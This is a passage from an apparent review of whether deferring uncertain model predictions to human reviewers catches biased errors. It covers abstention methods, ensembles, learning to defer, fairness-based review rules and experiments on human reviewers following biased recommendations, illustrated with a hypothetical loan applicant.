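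The models deferred between 16% and 23% of cases in each of four groups of students, divided by ability. The rate was lowest for the weakest students, at 16% to 17%, so the models were not simply treating weak students as uncertain. Question difficulty, student ability and several similar factors together explained at most 23% of the variation in the models' uncertainty.

But the threshold missed most errors. Mistakes were 1.45 to 1.60 times as common among the deferred predictions as among the rest, so the deferred fifth contained only about 27% to 29% of all mistakes. Sending the same share of each group to a teacher also doesn't guarantee equal protection. If a model makes twice as many mistakes about one group, that group may be left with twice as many uncorrected mistakes. This study is also a milder test than CelebA because ability is not a planted shortcut.

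*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives a general condition under which raising a confidence threshold never lowers accuracy on the cases that remain. Predictions in any range of confidence must be no more accurate, on average, than predictions above that range. Doku calls a range where this fails an inversion zone.

The condition held for 10,000 hospital stays that a model assigned to care pathways. Accuracy rose from 23% in the lowest of five confidence ranges to 94% in the highest, but more than half of the stays fell in the lowest range and only 233 in the highest. To be right 86% of the time, the model could decide only 8% of the stays, leaving the other 92% to people.

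The condition failed when the world had changed since training. Doku trained a model on early film ratings and tested it on later ones, using the number of past ratings as a measure of confidence. Abstaining on the least certain 10% reduced the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but abstaining on 25% raised it to 1.035. When the problem was instead missing data on new users, abstaining on more cases steadily reduced the error.

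The lender has almost no files similar to the newcomer's. This is a missing-data problem, so a measure based on the number of records should flag him. But if the lender had plenty of records from the postcode where the factory closed, the same measure would not flag someone there who had never worked at the factory.

Doku recommends testing for inversions on held-out data before using a threshold. A lender worried about bias would need group labels to run this test on each group separately. CelebA would pass for the population as a whole, since average accuracy rose with abstention, but would fail for the worst group.

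### Tests on language models

Recent tests of language models more often examine calibration or uncertainty than whether reviewers would see the biased errors. *The Confidence Trap* (Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma, 2026) compared the confidence of six models with human judgments of bias, using sentences with gendered pronouns. It found that Gemma-2 was the worst calibrated, and it proposed a calibration measure that accounts for gender disparities.

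*Are you sure?* (2025) tested 11 hate-speech detectors, including three large language models that classified text from a prompt. The detectors' uncertainty showed systematic biases against non-white people that did not appear in the F1 score, a common measure of accuracy. This is encouraging for auditing models, but a reviewer needs to know which individual decisions are wrong, and a pattern across a group does not identify them.

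*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a more direct statistic for language models that grade other models' answers: the share of all errors that were made with at least 90% confidence. If this share is low, a confidence threshold can send most errors to review. However, a model that is rarely confident will also have a low share, as GPT-4.1 mini did on one benchmark, and it can decide few cases without review. A lender could calculate this share and coverage for each group to see whose errors the threshold misses.

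Developers can also set a maximum error rate for every group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) does this for models answering test questions. The drawback is that a group with a high error rate will always get fewer answers than a group with a low one. If a lender used such a rule, the decisions the model still made might be similarly reliable for everyone, but many more people from one group would have to wait for a loan officer.

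### Whether better uncertainty estimates help

A single network's entropy is a fairly crude measure of uncertainty, so a better measure might reveal errors that entropy misses. The usual candidate is a deep ensemble, in which developers train several networks from different random starting points and average their predictions. *probly* (2026), a benchmark of many uncertainty methods, found no single best method, but deep ensembles were consistently among the best across its tasks.

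An ensemble can flag a case even when every member is confident, if the members disagree. Suppose three networks give our applicant a 5%, 5% and 95% chance of repaying. Each prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, but their average is 35%, which has an entropy of 0.93 bits, so her file would go to a loan officer. If all three networks had learned to penalize her postcode and each gave her a 12% chance, the average would also be 12%, and no loan officer would review her file.

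Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, found both patterns. They trained ensembles of three networks to sort handwritten digits, with a color that gave away the answer in some or all of the training pictures. They then tested the ensembles on ordinary zeros, which were absent from training. When the color clue was strong, each network was nearly certain of its answer, but the networks disagreed on most of the pictures, which exposed the problem. When the clue was a single colored pixel in every training picture, the networks began to agree again later in training. The zeros belonged to none of the categories the networks had learned, so they were also easier to flag than an ordinary applicant would be.

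Ensembles may be better at detecting noisy correlations than spurious ones. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) trains many models on random resamples of the data and abstains when they do not agree enough. Our applicant's postcode has 25 past borrowers, and in about 15% of resamples of them, seven or fewer would default, which would put the postcode's default rate below the lender's average. Models trained on different resamples might therefore disagree about her. But if the lender had 2,500 borrowers there and 1,000 defaults, almost every resample would show a high default rate, and the models would agree, even if the closed factory fully explained that rate.

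Using different models instead of retrained copies may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' mistakes are strongly correlated, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. The paper describes how this could lead several employers' hiring systems to screen out the same applicants.

*The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024) found that ensembles were better calibrated than their individual members for every group, but on some tasks the calibration error still differed significantly between groups. Monte Carlo dropout worked fairly evenly on the mathematics students, but on the five datasets Jones and colleagues tested, it showed the same general pattern as ordinary confidence scores, with slightly worse results.

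The choice of method can still matter a great deal. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) compared Monte Carlo dropout with test-time augmentation, which flips and rotates an image and checks whether the predictions change. The task was to mark blood vessels in retinal images. Test-time augmentation was much better at separating wrong pixels from right ones, scoring 0.881 against 0.722, where 0.5 is chance. With the best combination of uncertainty measure and deferral rule, deferring 25% of pixels cut the error rate among the rest by about 80%.

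Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, did not improve deferral. It multiplies every log-odds score by the same number, so the order of cases from most to least uncertain stays the same. For a lender with a fixed review band, the correction would change how many files fall inside it, but our applicant at 12% would still rank behind everyone closer to 50%. Maganti's study did not compare groups of patients, so it can't show whether the extra errors caught would be the biased ones.

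### Making accuracy more equal before adding review

Jones and colleagues had more success changing the model than changing the measure of confidence. They used group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, which trains a network to minimize the average error of the group where that error is highest. Before any abstention, the resulting models' accuracy was much more similar across groups. When these models abstained, accuracy for the worst group rose consistently, at a rate close to that of the even-handed reference. Small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays.

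The theorem helps explain this. Raising the worst group's accuracy above one half removes the clearest case in which abstention is harmful, and more equal error rates make it easier to match the reference. But equal accuracy alone would not guarantee the result, since two groups can have the same accuracy and very different numbers of confident errors. In these experiments, group DRO also made the worst group's margins much more like those of the other groups.

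There were a few exceptions. On MultiNLI, accuracy for two groups dropped when the model decided only about a fifth of all cases. Jones and colleagues inspected the 20 most confident predictions in those groups and found that the dataset's labels were wrong for 17. Some of what look like confident errors may therefore be labeling mistakes in the benchmark, especially when the model decides very few cases.

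Standard training still leaves large gaps when the misleading feature is strong. Delzer and Bender's uncorrected networks often reached perfect accuracy on minority examples in the training set but did consistently badly on minority groups in new data. A lender that checked only its training records could therefore conclude that its model treated groups equally and that uncertainty-based review was safe to add.

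Group DRO needs group labels during training, which a lender may not have. It also reduces the need for review, because a model with more equal accuracy across groups has less bias to correct. Uncertainty-based review is therefore more reliable when the model already works for every group.

### How far a limited review budget goes

An organization with few reviewers may still gain from sending them uncertain cases. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) compared two ways of choosing online comments for human moderators. Choosing the comments with the most uncertain predictions was over 30 percentage points more efficient in its use of moderators' time than choosing those with the highest toxicity scores. It also treated wrongly flagged and wrongly missed comments more evenly.

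Reviewers can still have to check a large share of cases. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) used a language model to assign patients' treatments to successive lines of therapy. To reduce the remaining errors to 5%, clinicians had to review 62.2% of patients when they started with the model's least confident assignments, compared with 81.9% when they chose patients at random and 44.6% when they used a different selection rule.

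When the review budget is smaller than the number of errors, even a perfect ranking leaves some errors unreviewed. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, built a test with 720 answers, 360 of them wrong, and a budget of 144 reviews. At least 216 wrong answers, or 60%, therefore had to go unreviewed. Ranking answers by estimated risk of error left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, close to the minimum, while random review left 80%.

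Some errors had no clear correction even after they were found. When Park and colleagues ranked answers by risk alone, fixed rules could use the available evidence to repair about 43 of the wrong answers selected for review. When they ranked by severity and ease of repair as well as risk, this rose to about 102, with almost the same number of wrong answers reviewed.

That improvement came from favoring certain types of error. In one run, the second ranking left only 6.7% of wrong numbers unreviewed, but it missed every answer that overstated the scope of the evidence. A lender that ranked files by how easily an officer could correct them might similarly favor typing errors in an income field over the effect of a postcode, which is much harder to see in a single file. Park and colleagues used a rule to measure repair and did not observe people doing it.

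Budgets also depend on whose losses the organization counts. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) sets the cost of human review against the cost of an undetected error when language models moderate content. If reviewers always catch the errors they see, review is worthwhile when

chance of error × cost of an undetected error > cost of review

Suppose reviewing a loan file costs $20 and an undetected error costs $100. The lender should then review any file with more than a 20% chance of error, which means files with predicted probabilities between 0.20 and 0.80. If an undetected error costs only $50, that range shrinks to between 0.40 and 0.60.

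In that study, the cost of an error was the business the company expected to lose when customers left. A lender that used the same method might count the interest it would have earned from our applicant but not what she would lose by being refused. It would then choose a narrower band and review fewer of the people its model had treated unfairly. The formula also relies on the model's estimate of the chance of error. At a score of 12%, that estimate is 12% however unfair the refusal, so her file would not go to a loan officer even with the $100 valuation.

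## Review rules that look for unfairness directly

Sending reviewers the cases with scores closest to one half is the best use of their time only under strict assumptions. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) assumes that the scores are calibrated, the reviewer is always right and the goal is overall accuracy. The first assumption fails for our loan applicant, whose score is 0.12 although her finances alone would give her 0.73. Other rules therefore use information besides the score, such as group membership, the reviewer's track record or a second version of the application.

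### Reversing close decisions by group

In 2012, Kamiran and colleagues proposed reject-option classification, which needs no reviewer despite its name. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of summaries of bias-correction methods, describes it as giving the favorable outcome to everyone from the disadvantaged group inside a band around the cut-off, and the unfavorable outcome to everyone from the advantaged group in that band. The software tool *fairmodels* (2021) gives the example of a cut-off of 0.6 and a band from 0.5 to 0.7. A disadvantaged applicant's score of 0.55 becomes 0.65, and an advantaged applicant's score of 0.65 becomes 0.55.

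*Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) describes the same rule as a way of weighting mistakes. Wrongly refusing a disadvantaged applicant counts θ/(1 − θ) times as much as wrongly approving one, and the weights are reversed for the advantaged group. Minimizing the expected weighted error then means approving disadvantaged applicants above 1 − θ and advantaged applicants above θ. If θ is 0.6, the cut-offs are 0.40 and 0.60.

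This would help our applicant at 0.45, provided the lender knew that she belonged to the disadvantaged group. At 0.12, the lender would still refuse her unless θ were above 0.88, and it would then also refuse every advantaged applicant who scored below 0.88. The rule also doesn't check whether bias lowered anyone's score. It would approve a member of her group whose finances justified a 0.45, and refuse an advantaged applicant whose score of 0.55 was accurate.

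A later method, from *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021), still lets the model abstain, but the center and width of the abstention band depend on the group. If a model scored one group too low, a lower band for that group could send more of its wrongly refused members to a reviewer.

### Learning where the reviewer is weak

Ordinary abstention puts the same price on every case that goes to a reviewer, as if the reviewer were equally good at all of them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, added the reviewer's own errors to that price. Their method, learning to defer, trains the model to minimize the sum over all cases of

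(1 − s) × model's loss + s × (reviewer's loss + γ)

where s is 1 if the case goes to the reviewer and 0 if the model decides it, and γ is the cost of a review. They proved that this is the same as ordinary abstention if the reviewer's loss is equal on every case.

Suppose the lender's model is wrong about 40% of seasonal shopkeepers, and loan officers are wrong about 45% of them. Deferring the shopkeepers to officers would add errors, even though they are uncertain cases. If the model is wrong about 20% of newcomers to the country and officers are wrong about only 5%, deferring the newcomers helps as long as the penalty for a review is less than 0.15 of an error. Madras and colleagues also penalize unequal error rates between groups, so the model can learn to send fewer cases from a group that the reviewer treats badly.

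They had no suitable records of real reviewers, so they trained a second network to stand in for one. On the COMPAS data, this network was also given whether a defendant had gone on to commit a violent crime, and its error rate was 24%, compared with 29% for the model. In one test they flipped 30% of its decisions about younger defendants to make it unreliable. The model that had learned to defer then sent it fewer young defendants and more older ones than an ordinary abstaining model did. The best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the simulated reviewer alone. In another test the simulated reviewer was strongly biased, and the model adapted by deferring cases from the two racial groups at different rates.

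Real reviewers may be less predictable than a network with a fixed flaw. The method also needs past cases with both a reviewer's decision and a known outcome. It has to use the whole case as input, because a simpler version that used only the model's score could not adjust to the unreliable reviewer.

Learning to defer can catch some confident errors, because training compares the model's score with the actual outcome. Under the loss function that Madras and colleagues use, a score of 0.12 for someone who repays gives a loss of 2.1, while a loan officer's estimate of 0.60 gives 0.5. Enough cases like our applicant's would therefore train the model to defer them. But a lender that refuses everyone who scores 0.12 never learns which of them would have repaid, so it lacks the outcomes this training needs.

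### Flagging confident decisions as unfair

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) presents a rule that can send a confident prediction to a reviewer because the prediction looks unfair. The rule uses two checks.

The first looks for subgroups that the model treats differently. It might find that the model predicts a low income for at least 85% of Black women aged 30 to 39 in management, but for fewer than half of other managers of that age. The second check, situation testing, applies to individuals in such a subgroup. It finds the ten most similar people in a reference group, such as white men, and the ten most similar people outside it. If the good outcome is more common among the first ten by over 30 percentage points, the prediction counts as unfair. What happens next depends on the model's confidence:

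| | Confident prediction | Uncertain prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the checks | The model decides | A reviewer decides |
| Fails the checks | A reviewer decides | The software reverses the prediction |

Lenders and colleagues reverse these predictions because they are probably wrong anyway. With enough review capacity, all the unfair predictions can go to a reviewer instead.

They tested the rule on US census data, using a model that predicted whether people had high incomes and decided about 80% of cases. Abstaining on uncertainty alone made the errors more unequal. The model missed a smaller share of high earners among white men but a larger share in the other groups, and the gap between white men and Black women reached 40 percentage points. With the fairness checks, the largest gap between groups was 20 points. The model was then right on 80% of the cases it decided, compared with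 83% when it abstained on uncertainty alone and 78% when it never abstained. The improvement was smaller for predicting reoffending from Wisconsin court records, but a lower threshold for situation testing made the error rates nearly equal.

The checks also give the reviewer a reason for each flag, which a middling score does not. In one of the census examples, many of the similar white men had more education and longer working hours than the woman whose case was flagged, so a reviewer might keep the prediction. In another, the similar white men closely matched the flagged woman, so a reviewer might override the prediction. Lenders and colleagues did not test whether real reviewers would make these distinctions.

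The rule needs group labels, and someone has to choose the reference group. It may also miss amplification, because situation testing compares outcomes in the records rather than the model's predictions. In our lender's records, 60% of borrowers in the applicant's postcode repaid, against 70% overall. Even if the lender listed postcode as a sensitive feature, a gap of about 10 points would usually pass the second check, however heavily the model penalized her for her postcode. A lower threshold would catch more cases like hers, but with only ten people on each side it would also flag many chance differences.

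### Abstaining when the records contradict both answers

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2026) replaces the model's confidence with a direct count of similar people. It sorts people into cells whose members are identical on every recorded feature. Identical people should get identical predictions, so the predictions in each cell must be all positive or all negative. The method then tests whether either answer is plausible.

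If K of the N people in a cell are positive, the method describes the true rate with a Beta(K + 1, N − K + 1) distribution, which narrows as the cell grows. It then calculates how likely a new sample of N people is to be all positive or all negative. When three of six people are positive, a new sample of six would be all positive about 5% of the time, so the method can't rule out either answer and uses broader groups to choose one. When 51 of 100 are positive, both answers are practically impossible, so it abstains.

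This method can catch some confident errors that a review band misses. In the earlier example, a lender's model scored 100 minority applicants at 0.20, although 50 of them would repay. If they formed one cell, the method would abstain on all of them. O'Neill and Costello found a similar case in COMPAS, where 45% of 126 men with identical records reoffended, but all three standard models they tested predicted that none would.

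The method abstained on 9.6% of COMPAS cases, 11.3% of a set of bank marketing records and 50.4% of census records, which suggests that the census features were too coarse to predict income for half the people. On the remaining COMPAS cases it was 77.6% accurate, compared with 67.4% to 68.7% for the other models. However, O'Neill and Costello measured accuracy on the same data that the method had used to make its predictions. COMPAS has 5,388 people in 1,485 cells, an average of fewer than four per cell, so some of that advantage may come from memorizing the data.

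The method currently requires features with a few fixed categories, so a lender would have to divide incomes into bands. It would probably not abstain on our applicant either. Few past borrowers would share both her postcode and her finances, so her result would depend on broader groups. If the records are biased, the method still treats them as evidence, a problem that O'Neill and Costello leave open.

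### Disagreement between equally accurate models

*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, which abstains when retrained models disagree, measures their agreement with self-consistency, the chance that two of them give a person the same answer. If B models split into B₀ votes for one answer and B₁ for the other, it is

1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

The researchers typically trained 101 models and abstained when self-consistency was below 0.75, so they made a prediction only when at least 87 of the models agreed. With one common type of model, almost half of the people in COMPAS failed this test, and for nearly a quarter the decision was essentially a coin flip.

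The rule chooses cases without group labels, and it found many errors. On an older set of census data, the error rate was close to 40% among the cases it set aside and 8% among those it decided. The gap between men and women in missed high earners fell from 6.3 to 4.1 percentage points. On mortgage records from New York, the rate of missed positives fell from about 10% to between 2% and 3% for both Hispanic and non-Hispanic applicants, though the gap between them rose from 0.7 to 1.1 points.

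Most of the unfairness in the tested benchmarks disappeared once variation between models was accounted for. This supports using disagreement between models to find bias from noisy correlations.

A strong spurious correlation, like the one left by the closed factory, appears in almost every resample, so all the models learn it. Someone who doesn't fit the pattern can then get the same wrong answer from all 101 models, which gives her a perfect self-consistency of 1. Suppose three models are each wrong about 20% of people. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together for only 0.8% of people. If they all relied on the same feature, they could be wrong together for as many as 20%. Adding more models would not help unless some of them had learned from data in which the pattern was weaker or absent.

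### Disagreement between two versions of a case

A developer can leave the model as it is, change the case, and see whether the decision changes. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) did this in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* with a hate-speech detector trained on English. They made a mixed Tamil and English version of each of 3,017 English posts, keeping the meaning the same. The system left up posts scoring below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80, and sent the rest to a reviewer.

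The outcome differed between the two versions for about 27% of posts. One harmless post describing Pacific Islanders as an indigenous racial group stayed up in English but was flagged in the mixed version. Across all harmless posts, the share flagged rose from 6.9% to 10.4%.

They then compared three rules for the mixed-language posts. The third sent a post to a reviewer whenever its two versions led to different outcomes.

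| Rule | Hateful posts left up | Harmless posts flagged | Posts sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original review band | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Single confidence threshold | 1.6% | 3.2% | 41.7% |
| Disagreement between versions | 0.3% | 4.6% | 35.5% |

Every harmless post flagged under the first rule was a confident error, because its score was above 0.80. Comparing the two versions removed more than half of these errors and sent about six more posts in every hundred to review. A stricter confidence threshold removed more of the errors but required more review and left up more hateful posts.

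The comparison was easier than it would be on a real platform, because the researchers already had the English originals. A platform would have to translate each post, and translation can introduce mistakes. People who often mix languages might also wait longer for their posts to appear, but Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues did not measure this.

The lender could try something similar by scoring our applicant again with a different postcode. If her score rose from 0.12 to 0.73, the decision would change and her file would go to a loan officer, even though the original prediction was confident. This works only if the lender changes the right feature. If the model had penalized her through dozens of weak features, changing the postcode alone would barely affect her score.

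### Searching for the pattern behind the errors

When nobody knows which feature to change, reviewers may be able to find it from the model's past mistakes. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) run a model on held-out labelled pictures and record its mistakes. They represent each picture as a point in the space used by CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text. For each class, they find the flat boundary that best separates the model's correct predictions from its mistakes. The direction across the boundary towards the mistakes represents what they have in common, and a new picture far along it resembles past errors, however confident the model is.

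They tested the method on CelebA photographs, with a model that had learned to judge age partly by gender because most of the older faces in its training data were men. Older women and younger men made up 33% of the test pictures but 89% of those it flagged. The method picked out these groups more reliably than selecting low-confidence cases did. It also worked better with CLIP's representation than with the model's own, probably because the model had memorized the few exceptions in its training data.

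On chest X-rays without fluid around the lung, the method flagged many images taken from front to back, which doctors can do when a patient is too ill to stand. Such images made up 38% of the total but 55% of the model's mistakes and 60% of the flags. The pattern was less clear among the model's least confident predictions. However, the method flagged 28% of these X-rays, although the model was wrong about only 13%, so a radiologist would have to check many correct predictions.

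The method needs true labels but not group labels. It finds only the most prominent type of error in each class. The main CelebA test used held-out pictures balanced by age and gender, which a developer may not have. A lender could fit a similar boundary to its application data, but it would again lack outcomes for the people it refused.

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look inside the model instead. Their method has four steps:

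1. Break the network's internal activity into about ten recurring visual patterns, such as feathers or open water.
2. For each picture that the network got wrong, calculate how its internal activity would have to change to correct the answer.
3. See which patterns that change switches on or off. If correcting missed waterbirds usually means adding water, and correcting false ones means removing it, the network is probably relying on water.
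4. Suppress the suspicious patterns when the network makes new predictions.

On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy for the worst group from 45.9% to 63.8% without retraining, while suppressing the same number of random patterns did not help. On CelebA, where the task was to recognize blond hair, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. The method used no group labels, and its held-out pictures had the same spurious correlation as the training data, so it is more practical than methods that need balanced data.

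But the worst group's accuracy was still low, and the method needs enough mistakes to analyze. It also works poorly on features that are spread across a picture. On CelebA, the suspicious patterns seemed to capture hair length and shape and were only weakly related to gender. Vitry and colleagues used the patterns to change the model, without involving a reviewer. A developer could also send a case to a reviewer whenever suppressing a pattern changed the decision, but Vitry and colleagues did not test this.

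### Random audits and how the rules compare

The targeted rules can all miss a bias that their designers did not anticipate. A random audit avoids this by giving every confident decision the same chance of review. If 1% of confident decisions are biased errors, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the sample contains none, the true rate is probably below 1%.

These figures hold only if the reviewer recognizes a biased error, and a problem in a small group can be missed. If a group accounts for 3% of confident decisions, a sample of 300 will contain about nine of its members. A lender with group labels could draw a separate sample from each group. It could also approve a small random share of the applicants its model refuses. Some of them would default, but the lender would learn which ones repay. Learning to defer and the search for error patterns both require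 that repayment data.

A random audit corrects few errors, since checking 2% of confident decisions will find only about 2% of the mistakes among them. It is mainly useful for measuring how many errors the other rules miss. The table shows that most of the alternatives can catch at least some confident errors, but each needs information that a model's score does not provide.

| Rule | What it needs | Can it reach confident errors? | Main weakness |
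|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-based review | The model's score | No | Misses biased errors outside the band |
| Reject-option classification | Group labels | Only with a very wide band | Reverses decisions without checking them |
| Learning to defer | Known outcomes and reviewers' past decisions; group labels to correct for bias | Yes, if similar cases have known outcomes | Tested only with simulated reviewers |
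| Unfairness-based abstention | Group labels and a reference group | Yes | Can miss bias that the model adds to the records |
| Bayesian abstention | Many identical records | Yes, if the records are clearly mixed | Accepts biased records as evidence |
| Disagreement between models | Many retrained models | Yes, for noisy correlations | Models that share a spurious feature agree |
| Disagreement between versions | A second version of each case | Yes, if the change affects the misleading feature | Someone has to know what to change |
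| Error directions | Held-out cases with true labels | Yes, if they resemble past errors | Flags many correct decisions |
| Gradient probes | Labeled mistakes and access to the network | Yes, by changing the model | Weak on features spread across a picture |
| Random audit | Reviewers' time | Yes, in proportion to the sample | Corrects few individual errors |

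## Experiments with human reviewers

Under most of these rules, a person reviews the case and has to recognize a biased decision and change it. Researchers have tested this by giving people biased or mistaken recommendations and measuring how often they followed them. In one hiring experiment, people copied the model's bias almost exactly. In the most encouraging study, which used records from a child-welfare hotline, staff overrode wrong scores more often than right ones.

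These studies did not select cases by the model's uncertainty. A loan officer who knows a file was sent for review because its score was middling might trust the recommendation less than the studies' participants did.

### Shortlists that copied the model's bias

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to choose job candidates for interview. Each scenario described an occupation and showed five résumés. Two belonged to White men and two to men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the researchers had matched these four for quality. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, so choosing him showed that a participant was not paying attention. Participants had four minutes to pick three candidates, so anyone who picked only qualified ones had to take two from one group and one from the other.

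Each participant completed four scenarios. The first had no recommendations. The other three, in random order, had recommendations from a simulated AI model that was either neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias was based on preferences that Wilson and colleagues had measured in real language models. The severely biased model recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and management analyst.

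| Advice | How often the model favored White candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased toward White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased toward White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

People treated the groups evenly when they had no advice, and followed the model's bias in either direction when they had it. For low-status jobs, they sided with the severely biased model about 85% of the time. Rating the advice as poor did little to protect people from the bias. For high-status jobs, even these people were 44.6% less likely to favor White candidates when the model was severely biased against that group.

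Marin-Llobet and colleagues interpret these results as showing that people resisted the bias only when it was extreme and obvious. But ordinary disagreement with the recommendations could produce similar results. Someone who followed nine in ten recommendations without noticing any bias would favor White candidates 90% of the time under severe bias and 69% under moderate bias. The observed rate under moderate bias was 75%, and the experiment may have been too small to distinguish that from 69%. Even if people did resist the bias, they changed only about one choice in ten.

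The four main candidates were equally good, so following the advice was never a mistake in any single choice. People might resist more if a model recommended a visibly weaker candidate. However, the files in a review band may often be close calls for the loan officer as well as the model, and a recommendation can easily sway a close decision.

### Professionals who knew about the bias

A warning made little difference in an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of an investment's return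 to pay back to a lender. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

A third of the participants decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest used a system that considered both and favored men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a separate grade for each characteristic, so participants could see that men gained marks for their gender.

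Participants followed the biased system as often as the fair one. Neither had much influence, since participants chose the applicant with a much better grade only about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. But the biased system still made Italian applicants and women less likely to be chosen. Participants who decided alone had slightly favored women, choosing a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. The paper reports that the biased system turned this into discrimination against women. The Commission's longer account, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), more cautiously describes a smaller preference for women overall and a bias against them among male participants.

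Participants also overrode the fair system in favor of the kinds of applicants they had said they preferred. These preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without AI. The EU Policy Lab, in *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Participants ignored nearly half of all recommendations, but their overrides did not target the bias, so they reversed as large a share of sound recommendations as of biased ones. Their choices were no better than picking applicants at random. Bankers using the biased system earned an average of 110 points and would have earned 120 by following its advice. The system's advantage is probably overstated, because the researchers had trained it on the same applicants. The professionals also had only the information that the system had,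 so they had little basis for knowing when it was wrong.

### Marks that teachers could check

In a study of Greek teachers, by contrast, the reviewers could see the evidence of an error. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave each of 1,339 teachers one student exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing whether each of the five answers was correct. The proposed mark was either too harsh, for work with four correct answers that deserved an 8, or too lenient, for work with only one correct answer that deserved a 2. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed mark to a colleague or to an AI system, and the teachers then gave their own mark.

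Accepting the proposed mark would leave an error of three points. The last column shows how much of that error the teachers removed on average.

| Proposed mark | Attributed to | Average error after review | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | Colleague | 1.38 points | 54% |
| Too harsh | AI | 1.58 points | 47% |
| Too lenient | Colleague | 1.93 points | 36% |
| Too lenient | AI | 1.81 points | 40% |

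After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.30 points, or 22%, compared with the colleague's label when the mark was too harsh (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50 points). The small difference for lenient marks could easily be due to chance.

The paper calls the remaining error a "fairness gap", but this gap is the distance from the correct mark, not a difference between groups of students. The experiment therefore tests whether teachers correct an unfair mark, not whether they correct a bias against a group. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, registered a trial that addresses the second question more directly by putting randomly chosen student names on identical work and measuring the difference in marks.

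It is less clear why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to how competent teachers thought the AI was. But they asked teachers about competence only after the marking, and they report that teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI.

The label's effect was also small compared with the error that remained under either label. Even when the label attributed the harsh mark to a colleague, teachers removed only about half of the error, although they had a list of right and wrong answers in front of them. Some of the remaining error may reflect their own views of the work, but we can't tell how much because every teacher saw a proposed mark. A loan officer has a harder task, because no list in the file shows whether our applicant will repay.

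### Call screeners who overrode wrong scores

The best evidence for human review comes from a software fault. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a tool that scores calls to its child-welfare hotline from 1 to 20 by the risk to the children involved. Call screeners then decide whether the county should investigate. The tool labels the highest-risk calls mandatory, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated.

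After the county introduced the tool in 2016, a fault made some database queries return zeros instead of the real values, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what the screeners did. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction.

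Screeners investigated 66% of the calls labeled mandatory, but only 57% of those labeled mandatory by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate a call that should have been mandatory, however low its displayed score was.

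Later decisions suggest that many of these overrides were right. Among calls in the 11-to-15 range that screeners chose to investigate, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that screeners followed the tool differently by race in a way that would add to existing disparities.

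The results were less encouraging when scores were too high. Most calls mistakenly labeled mandatory still led to an investigation, though some may have warranted one for other reasons. Screeners showed little sign of correcting overestimates outside the highest range of scores.

Unlike the professionals in Italy and Germany, the screeners had information that the tool lacked. They had heard the call, and they could look up the county's records, which still held the correct values. They had also made this kind of decision before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this helped, but they studied past records, so they could not vary one factor at a time.

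A faulty database query is also easier to catch than a biased model. If the lender's records showed our applicant's income as zero, a loan officer could compare that with her payslips. But if a model puts too much weight on her postcode, checking her file won't reveal the error, because every entry is correct. The study also treated the recalculated score as the right one, so if the tool were biased against some families, the study would count a screener who agreed with that score as having corrected an error.

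### Why one file rarely reveals a bias

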